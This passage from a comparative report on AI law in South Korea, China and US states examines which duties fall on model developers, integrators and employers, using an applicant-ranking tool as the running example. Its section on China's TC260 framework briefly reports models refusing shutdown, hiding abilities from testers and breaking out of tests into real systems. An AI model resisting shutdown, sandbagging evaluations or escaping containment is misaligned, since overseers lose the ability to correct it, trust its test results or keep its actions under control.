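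The duty guideline gives separate advice on meeting the high-impact duties with open models. A company that trains its own model can inspect it and retrain it to remove a fault. One that uses an open model should check the publisher's documentation for known weaknesses, test the model through its inputs and outputs, and correct problems with filters, instructions or fine-tuning. It should also watch for security updates and plan how to switch models quickly. This advice is realistic for a small integrator. The guideline is less realistic about the original developer, which is supposed to give information and training to downstream businesses. Park points out that a developer that publishes weights on a site such as Hugging Face may not know who those businesses are.

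### Where the two sets of duties add up

A company can have both the safety duties and the high-impact duties for one system, as Stimson Center notes. For a single company in arrangement 1, they compare as follows:

| Subject | Large-compute safety (Article 32) | High-impact use (Article 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Adopt a risk policy, assign staff to carry it out, and review it regularly |
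| Protecting users | No separate duty, but the company must monitor and respond to safety accidents | Check the data, test the system, monitor it in use and act on feedback |
| Documentation | Send the results to the ministry | Keep evidence for five years and publish the main points |

The risk management duties overlap most. Both last for the system's whole life and involve the same steps, so one team could use one procedure and one risk register for both. As in the EU, the two duties would cover different risks, such as cyberattacks under Article 32 and unfair rankings under Article 34.

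The company can also use the same software to monitor accidents and users' complaints, though a ranking that disadvantages women might never register as a safety accident. The documentation work is similar, but the ministry receives the safety results, while the public gets the main points of the company's risk, explanation and user-protection plans, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the high-impact system. The company can leave out trade secrets.

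Complying with Article 32 does not automatically satisfy Article 34. Article 34(3) gives credit for equivalent measures taken under other laws, but Article 32 is part of the same act. The decree applies this rule to products such as digital medical devices and self-driving cars, which have their own safety laws. Extending the credit to risk management under Article 32 would save large developers some paperwork, but the credit should not cover tests for unfair rankings, which Article 32 does not clearly require.

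Because one ministry is in charge, a company at least avoids explaining the same system to two regulators, which is an advantage over the EU's split supervision in arrangement 2.

### Penalties and the grace period

The ministry can order a company to correct a breach or suspend the activity, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a large AI company, a suspension order would matter far more than the fine. The EU maximum for similar breaches by such a company is at least several hundred times as high. Nobody can be fined for skipping the impact assessment, because the duty, as repeated in the ministry's impact assessment guideline, is only to "make efforts" to carry one out. Suppliers do have a commercial reason to carry one out, because public bodies must give priority to assessed products.

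The ministry is not imposing fines for at least the first year, so the grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027. During that period, it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to DigitalToday's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The duties already apply, however. A bill to postpone them for three years failed, and *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had refused to suspend them but promised to enforce them flexibly.

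### Too vague, or too weak

Industry groups mostly complain that companies cannot tell what the act requires of them. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, criticises the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected that the draft decree did not clearly separate the duties of those who build AI from the duties of those who integrate it into services. It also wanted "user" to mean only the person who receives the final product. A critic quoted by Financial News (2026) argued that the act confuses high impact with high risk. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still questioning the criteria for high-impact AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

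Park adds that the ministry has given developers tasks they cannot perform, such as monitoring a system after an employer has installed it, and has burdened small resellers for the benefit of larger customers. The point about developers is convincing, but the one about resellers is weaker because Article 27(3) lets a reseller rely on much of the developer's work.

Civil society groups object that the act protects too few people. In *S. Korea*, Lee (2025) reported a debate over the draft decree in which one side called AI "effectively unregulated" and the other said the rules harmed competitiveness. The day after the act took effect, four groups accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission had also asked for a stronger decree. DigitalToday reported a separate complaint about the most capable models. At a forum in June 2026, a lawyer argued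 that existing security rules assume defenders can block known threats, an approach that does not work against AI that finds new ones.

The ministry has replied that the act prepares for risks and does not overregulate, citing the small number of systems covered, the grace period and its advice service for companies. This answers the complaint about burdens fairly well, but it tends to confirm the complaint that the act is weak. The complaint about weakness is the stronger of the two for hiring. A person rejected by a ranking tool may be unable to use the act at all, because the tool is not fully automated, the employer has no duties and the supplier's main obligation is to protect the employer.

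### Amendments in 2026

The first amendment does little about these problems. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and its last parts took effect on 21 July 2026 with a revised decree. It mainly promotes AI in the public sector and supports people who have difficulty using AI. The draft decree added job seekers and women returning from career breaks to that group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). It did so because they have limited access to expensive AI services, but the change could also help them as applicants, since Article 35 now requires impact assessments to consider such groups.

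More changes may follow. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reported that members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety, which could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Another would require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI output and service businesses to add visible ones. A third would extend the high-impact list, which already covers hiring, to job placement, task allocation and personnel management. All nine were still at an early stage in August.

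The national AI action plan of February 2026 goes further. According to Park, it instructs the ministry to change whom the act protects from the "user" to the "affected person", to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. The ministry has set up a task force, but Park doubts that all of these changes will reach the final bill. The first would matter most to job applicants, but not if the ministry still applied the high-impact rules only to fully automated hiring, because an employer could then avoid those rules by having a recruiter approve the tool's shortlist.

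## China: service filings in place of a compute threshold

Unlike the rules in South Korea and the EU, China's main binding rules do not appear to identify the most capable AI by counting the operations used to train it. Most Chinese duties begin when a company offers an AI service to the public in China, and the service needs a security assessment if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A tool that ranks job applicants may therefore need a government filing when used on a public job site but not when used inside an employer's personnel department, even if both versions run on the same model.

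### The rules on services

China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued rules for particular kinds of service, usually together with several ministries. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, covers these rules from 2022 onwards.

| Rules on | In force since | Services covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
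| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or schedule | Explain the basic logic, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and avoid unreasonable price differences |
| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Online services that generate or edit text, voices, images or virtual people, and the firms that supply their technology | Label content that could mislead people, and check users' identities |
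| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China | Use lawful training data, prevent illegal content and discrimination, and protect users' data |
| Labels | September 2025 | Services that the first three sets of rules cover | Add visible or audible labels, and hidden marks in each file's metadata |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Services that imitate a person and offer the public continuing emotional interaction | Limit addiction, and protect children and older users |

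The third set, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), has a much narrower scope than its April 2023 draft. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as strict and as covering everything from model development to the finished service. The final version, issued three months later, was much friendlier to innovation. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. According to Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023), this greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI in their own work.

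The Interim Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. A company that offers its model this way therefore counts as a provider, not merely a supplier. The rules on synthetic content similarly require both the service's provider and the company that supplies its technology to file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion.

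The labelling rules affect a hiring tool only slightly. If a job site uses a language model to explain each applicant's rank, and recruiters can download the explanations, the file probably needs a visible label as well as a hidden mark. The CAC enforces labelling where it cares most about the content. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), lists a February 2026 campaign against false information spread without AI labels.

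### Capability as influence over people

The heavier duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), which took effect on 30 November 2018, four years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it was not written to measure the power of today's models. The provisions cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streams, and any other online service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

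A small model that writes posts for a forum with a million members therefore has the relevant capability, while a far larger model that a company uses only to design chips does not.

This trigger suits what the CAC is trying to control. Article 4 of the Interim Measures first requires upholding core socialist values, and it prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country. A model trained with little compute can write a banned slogan as easily as one trained with a lot, so a compute threshold would miss most of the problem, and the number of people a service reaches is a better guide. In a December 2025 draft of the rules on human-like services, one trigger for a security assessment was a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

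Chinese law and policy mostly promote the expansion of computing power. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promotes computing infrastructure in the same article that calls for AI risk monitoring. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 lists computing power, data and algorithms as areas where the law needs improvement, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Neither sets a number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties.

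Ethics rules are an exception to the focus on finished services. Since December 2023, general measures on science and technology ethics have required a second review, by outside experts, when an organisation develops algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. Ten government departments added specific measures for AI in spring 2026, which Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) describes as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. A developer may therefore need an ethics review long before it has a service to file. But for most models, the requirement again depends on how the model might influence people.

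### Filing a model and registering an application

A company that wants to offer its own model to the public, in a service that could influence opinion, goes through a national filing:

1. The company assesses the security of the service, either itself or through an outside body. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office. The application includes the assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
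3. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national CAC.
4. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

This is formally only a filing, but companies generally wait for its number before they launch, so it works much like a licence. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company must also file its algorithm in a separate online system, giving the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment.

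The test questions show roughly what the CAC is looking for. Requirements published in 2024 by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, called for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. Testers had to ask the model at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. A national standard replaced these requirements in November 2025. Of the 31 risks on the 2024 list, nine concerned discrimination, including by sex, age, occupation and health. So the model behind a public hiring tool has had some testing for bias, but a model that answers questions about women acceptably may still rank women's job applications too low.

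If an application directly calls a model already on the national register, its provider only has to register the application with the local CAC office. The provider does not have to repeat the model's assessment, but it must show users which filed model the application runs on.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals to the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives figures for January and February 2026, and a later notice from the same source covers March and April.

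| Period | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 95 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

Registrations more than quadrupled in 2025, while filings grew about two and a half times, as one would expect with more firms building on existing models. Filings and registrations are also concentrated in a few places. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports over 200 filed models in the city, 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications.

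The register covers far more models than a compute threshold would. Epoch AI had identified only 33 models worldwide above the EU's 10^25 threshold by mid-2025. But an entry in the register contains almost no information about how powerful a model is, and a very powerful model may be missing if its maker only uses it internally.

### The recruitment tool on a job site and inside a company

Suppose a public job site lets any employer advertise a vacancy and get a ranked list of applicants, with a sentence or two explaining each rank. Generating these explanations makes the site a generative service. If it produced only scores, the Interim Measures probably would not apply, but the rules on recommendation algorithms could, because they cover ranking and filtering.

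It is unclear whether the site serves "the public", because the Interim Measures do not define the term. A service that any business can join probably counts, but one that a vendor sells under separate contracts to five large employers is harder to classify. It is also doubtful that a list of candidates for a warehouse job has any capacity for social mobilisation. But many job sites also have chat, company reviews and public posts, which resemble the functions in the 2018 provisions, so a cautious site would file or register.

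The table assumes that it does, and that the employer in the last column builds the tool for its own vacancies.

| How the tool gets its model | Public job site | Employer's internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One company makes the model and the tool | The company files the model nationally, and may have to register the tool as well | No filing, however large the model |
| 2. The tool calls another company's model | The model's maker files the model and the site registers the tool | The employer files nothing; the maker files the model if it also offers it to the public |
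| 3. The tool runs on a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | The site probably has to file its own version | No filing |

In arrangement 2, registration saves the job site a great deal of work, but it is available only to integrators using a model whose maker has already filed it. The site is also a provider, so it must handle complaints, protect users' data and deal with illegal output, whatever the model's maker has done.

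Article 4 matters more to applicants. It requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination, including by sex, age, occupation and health, when they design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models, and supply services. This duty covers both companies' work, so if the tool marks down women, neither the model's maker nor the job site can simply blame the other. However, the Interim Measures give the site no equivalent of the EU's right to a written agreement on information and technical access, so the site must rely on its contract to find out what the maker knows about discrimination.

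In Arrangement 3, fine-tuning the model could move the integrator from a local registration to a full national filing in China, even though the same change was far too small to make it a model provider in the EU. Registration in China is for applications that directly call a filed model, and a fine-tuned copy no longer gives the answers that the original assessment covered.

This requirement makes some sense, because even light fine-tuning can remove safeguards. But it is a heavy one for a small software firm, which might have to test thousands of answers, many on politically sensitive subjects, for a tool that ranks warehouse workers.

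The Interim Measures do not apply to a hiring tool if the employer's recruiters are its only users, so the employer avoids all of these obligations, including the rule against discrimination. This exclusion is reasonable for an assistant that drafts internal emails, but it works badly for hiring because the tool ranks applicants from outside the company. Ranking an applicant too low harms her just as much when only the employer's staff can use the tool.

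The employer can also lose the exclusion by accident. If it adds a chatbot to its careers page to answer applicants' questions, it is probably offering a generative service to the public, though the ranking tool behind that page could remain internal even if both use the same model.

### When only the law on personal data applies

The main protection left for these applicants is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which also applies to public job sites. Processing personal data triggers the law, regardless of the size of the model or the number of people who can use the tool.

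Article 55 requires an employer to assess the effects on the people concerned before it uses their personal data for automated decisions, and to keep the report for at least three years. Article 24 requires the decisions to be transparent and the results fair. An applicant can demand an explanation of a decision with a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision that the employer made solely by automated means.

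The last right has the same weakness as South Korea's rule on fully automated hiring. Even if a recruiter reads only the top of the list, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The duty of fairness is harder to avoid because it applies even when the decision is not solely automated. But the law defines automated decision-making as analysing or evaluating people by computer and then making a decision, so an employer might claim that a ranking is only advice, though that claim is weak if the ranking determines whose applications anyone reads.

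The law puts the main responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process the data, which here is normally the employer. In the EU, by contrast, the integrator has most of the duties for the tool, and in South Korea the ministry treats the employer as a user with no duties. The Chinese employer may know very little about the model, but Article 59 requires a company that processes personal data on the employer's behalf to help it comply with the law.

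Who must give that assistance depends on who handles the applications. In arrangement 2, the model's maker receives them over the internet, so it may have to help. The integrator needs the employer's consent before passing the processing on to the maker. In arrangement 3, the publisher of the weights never sees an application and owes the employer nothing under Article 59, even if the unfairness comes from the original training.

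If the model runs on servers abroad, the employer also has to consider the rules on exporting personal data. Serious breaches of the law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan, about $7 million, or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Employment law prohibits discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence from a system that only the employer can see.

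### What 2026 added

The most detailed new rules concern AI companions. The Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services (2026), issued on 10 April and in force since 15 July, apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists companions, emotional care and virtual relationships among the services covered. The measures probably do not cover a chatbot that conducts a friendly 20-minute job interview, because it does not offer continuing emotional interaction.

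These measures are also unclear about integrators. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the measures do not make clear enough which companies they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If one company makes a model and another turns it into a virtual girlfriend, the second can limit how long a lonely user talks to it, but the first may be the only one able to correct a model that encourages dependence. Separate duties would also be useful for hiring tools.

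The CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as important because the government had previously treated agents as just another application of language models. The guidelines are a policy document that promotes agents as much as it restrains them, so they lack the force of the measures on companions.

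Progress on a general AI law has been slow. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In May a State Council plan aimed to speed up comprehensive legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no national AI statute.

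According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on companies, the government would use transition periods and let them test new products under supervision in regulatory sandboxes. The mention of developers matters because a binding duty to disclose incidents during development would cover models that the present service rules leave out. But an official's remarks at a press conference are weak evidence of what the law will contain.

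### Voluntary guidance on the most capable systems

TC260 deals with risks that the filing system largely does not cover. It has published a version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The second version added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in Chinese standards work about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI.

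The third version, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026 according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), is more specific about both. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test and into real computer systems. The last closely matches what OpenAI disclosed in July. The framework also warns that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards and that its maker cannot update every copy.

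The framework grades a system's risk by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Level of intelligence is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a capability trigger. The framework combines it with setting and scale, which the EU mostly handles under separate rules. A moderately capable model that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers could in principle get a high grade because of its setting and scale.

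The guidance also now divides responsibilities differently. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) had separate advice for model developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users. Version 3.0 still names developers, service providers and users, but arranges its advice by activity: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. This suits an integrator better, because a firm that fine-tunes a model, builds a hiring tool and operates it for employers can follow the advice for each activity without first deciding what kind of company it is.

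A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still judge companies against it when supervising them. This is plausible because companies need the CAC's acceptance to launch, but the framework helps much less with a model that its maker never intends to launch. Testing is also incomplete. An official from the CAC's technical centre said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular expert testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and weak safeguards was urgently needed.

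### Less repeated work, and several gaps

For integrators, the best feature of the Chinese design is the link between filing and registration. The model's maker does the long assessment once, and integrators can rely on it for hundreds of applications. This is quicker than in the EU, where integrators have to assemble their own evidence about the model, but it is also less informative, because a filing number doesn't prove that the model can judge job applications fairly.

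The service rules still overlap with one another. A job site could have to file a recommendation algorithm, register a generative application, label its output and assess the effects of its automated decisions on applicants. It would repeat much of the same description of the tool in several documents. The CAC is involved in most of this supervision, so the overlap should be easier to reduce than when several regulators are involved.

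The most serious gap is in the treatment of powerful models that stay inside a company. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased agent broke into another firm's servers during a test, the laboratory could face penalties under hacking and data security laws, but the Interim Measures would not have required it to assess that risk beforehand. The argument for exempting development is that most models do little harm before anyone uses them, and that early paperwork would slow research. The break-ins of July 2026 have weakened that argument for the most capable agents, but not for the thousands of small models that universities and start-ups train.

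The words "in China" create another gap. Figures cited by ifeng show that Chinese open-source models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones, and that developers have made more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. A company that publishes only weights is not obviously offering a service to the public, and a foreign firm that uses those weights to build a hiring tool for foreign employers is clearly outside the Interim Measures. The employers and their job applicants have to rely on their own countries' laws, and the company that trained the model may have no duty under Chinese law to consider them.

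The planned general law could deal with internal hiring tools fairly easily, without bringing every office chatbot into the filing system. It could extend the duty to prevent discrimination to any internal tool that helps a company make decisions about people outside it, and require the model's maker to answer reasonable questions about known biases even if the maker never receives the job applications.

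## United States: state frontier-model laws beside state laws on automated decisions

Like China, the United States has no general AI law. Congress has not passed a law on the largest models or on automated hiring, so most duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have capability-triggered laws for companies that train the largest models. Colorado has a deployment-triggered law on automated decisions, while Illinois and California regulate automated hiring through their employment and privacy rules. A job applicant in Denver who is ranked by a model may therefore have rights under Colorado law, even though only other states regulate the model itself.

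### Three frontier-model laws with the same thresholds

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first of the three. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer of such a model counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

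New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same two figures.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers: published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
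| Large developers: statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers: independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York amended its frontier-model law before it took effect, bringing it closer to California's. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier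 AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws now form a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer must also report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in each report, and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state.

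Under the state frontier-model laws, a catastrophe must come from a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime without human supervision or escapes control. This definition does not cover hiring discrimination, even if a model ranked women too low for every employer in the country.

The revenue test also limits enforcement, because in all three laws the civil penalties for breaking the main duties apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells almost nothing must publish a report on the model, but it faces none of these penalties if it doesn't. Other state laws might still provide a remedy, and California's whistleblower protections cover smaller frontier developers too. But leaving companies with very capable models and little revenue almost free of penalties is hard to justify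 by their ability to pay.

All three laws count the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But an integrator that fine-tunes a frontier model does not necessarily become a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. If an open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and an integrator adds 1.8 × 10^21, the integrator has a frontier model but has used far too little compute to be a frontier developer. Illinois's definition is worded differently but probably leads to the same result.

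This wording works less well for large modifications. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds a further 6 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 probably makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has crossed the threshold by itself. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would have become the modified model's provider after adding 2 × 10^25.

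### What Colorado requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, sets no compute threshold. It covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology must process personal data, and its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome.

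The definition expressly includes ranking, so the recruitment tool is covered even though a recruiter chooses whom to interview. Having someone approve the shortlist does not exempt the employer, though it might in South Korea. A tool that only summarises applications is not covered if it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision.

The developer of a covered tool must give each deployer:

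- the intended uses, and any known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, "to the extent known"
- the tool's known limitations and risks
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its results
- other information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to the people affected

The developer can protect trade secrets but must tell the deployer when it withholds information that the deployer needs for its notices. It must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time.

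The employer's duties arise at different stages of an application. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the tool ranks them, and the recruiter interviews 20.

1. Before using the tool, the employer tells applicants about it. A prominent notice with a link on the application page is enough.
2. Within 30 days of the decision, it sends the 180 rejected applicants a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It also explains how they can ask for details, such as the tool's name, its developer and the personal data it used.
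3. A rejected applicant can ask how to correct factual errors in that data.
4. The applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The last right, to human review, requires a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the original evidence and does not simply defer to the tool. If 18 of the 180 ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the recruiter needs six hours. Most employers could manage that, but one with 50,000 applicants might argue that human review is not commercially reasonable. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights and on the notices by 1 January 2027.

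Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general considers correction possible. The act gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the department needs another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers most large employers in the state, so compliance will depend heavily on companies' willingness.

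### What the repealed act would have required

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts those preventive duties with the new law's focus on notice. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, businesses had criticised the old act's broad risk-management duties and its required impact assessments.

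The old act would have required most employers using the recruitment tool to have a risk management programme and to complete a yearly assessment that covered possible discrimination. The new act doesn't require anyone to test whether the tool ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Applicants lose the most from this change, because a person who receives one rejection letter can't see a pattern across 200 applications. The old act would also have burdened employers by making them assess a tool built on a model they knew little about. The legislature could have reduced that burden by asking the tool's developer to do the testing, but it removed the duty altogether.

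Discrimination remains illegal. Under the new act, courts hearing cases under the state's discrimination laws divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was responsible. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory conduct, so Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their contracts immediately. A software firm that sells a biased tool can therefore no longer require the employer to cover all the damages, at least if the employer uses the tool as the firm intended.

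### The three arrangements in Colorado

In arrangement 1, the AI company that makes both the model and the recruitment tool is the developer, and the employer is the deployer. The company can describe the training data because it chose it. If the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company is also a frontier developer in the other states and can reuse some wording in both sets of documents. For example, a list of intended uses and restrictions belongs in both the public report on the model and the documents for Colorado employers. The rest of the work is mostly separate, as in the EU.

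If the company sells a general chatbot, Colorado's law on automated decisions may not cover it. The law excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information or generate content. The exclusion applies only if nobody markets, configures, contracts or intends the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in one. The EU Commission's draft guidelines also let a company exclude high-risk uses, but all the company's materials must be consistent with the exclusion.

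The outcome is unclear when a recruiter ignores the policy and has the chatbot rank 200 applicants. The exclusion does not apply if "a person" intends the technology for such a decision, and the recruiter is a person. The employer could therefore become a deployer and have to send 180 notices. The chatbot's maker would still not have to give the employer any documents, because the disclosure duties apply only to uses for which the maker marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product. This is a reasonable result for an employer that knowingly broke the policy, but it does not help the applicants.

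**Arrangement 2.** The integrator is the developer of the recruitment tool. Whether the model's maker is one too depends on several provisions:

- Someone who makes a component is a developer if they designed, marketed or contracted it for use in a covered tool.
- They are not a developer if another company builds the component into such a tool without their actual knowledge.
- An earlier developer drops out when an unaffiliated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use.
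- The disclosure duties cover only uses for which the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology.

The law probably does not cover a company that sells access to a general model, never mentions recruitment and does not ask what its customers build. Because the law tests for actual knowledge, the company has a reason not to ask. A contract that names applicant ranking as the purpose would probably make the company a developer.

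Even then, the integrator may not get the information it needs, because the act requires developers to give their documents to deployers but doesn't require them to inform other developers. Nobody has to tell the integrator when the model's maker updates the model and the rankings change, yet the integrator must notify employers of any material update that it knows or should know about.

The maker of a general model can therefore fall outside the law while the companies that use it lack important information. Colorado is unusual in that this need not put anyone in breach. The integrator must describe the training data only as far as it knows it, so it can honestly write that the model's maker has not disclosed the data. The employer has to give applicants certain details only if it received them from the developer. The resulting notice can be lawful and still tell applicants very little.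 In the EU, by contrast, an integrator without the necessary information cannot complete its conformity assessment properly.

The missing information can still cause legal trouble for the employer. A person who reviews a rejection must be able to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The tool may give a fluent reason for each ranking, but a language model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what determined the result. Complying with the act is also no defence if an applicant sues for discrimination.

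If the bias came from the model's original training, the act's rule for dividing fault may not cover the company that trained it, since the rule applies only to developers and deployers. That company could still be liable under other laws, and the act does not stop the parties from bringing others into the case. But the employer and the integrator would have to prove a flaw in a model that neither can inspect.

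**Arrangement 3.** An integrator that downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them for recruitment is again the developer. The law probably does not cover the model's publisher, for the same reasons as in arrangement 2, and the publisher may have no contact with the integrator. As in the EU, the integrator can at least test its own copy.

Colorado also treats retraining more leniently than the EU, where an employer that retrains the tool on its own hiring decisions may become its provider. In Colorado, a modification is substantial only if it changes the tool's intended use, and the retrained tool still ranks applicants. The employer therefore remains only a deployer, even if the retraining makes the rankings much less fair.

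The frontier-model laws do not supply the missing information either. Developers' reports on new models under these laws are public, so an integrator can read about intended uses and restrictions, but none of the three laws requires the developer to answer an integrator's questions. The developer may lack information too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which New York's governor accepted that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified.

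A separate California law, AB 2013, is more useful here. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. An integrator in Colorado can read that summary too, but a general description of the data will not show whether the model undervalues career breaks.

### Applicants in Illinois and California

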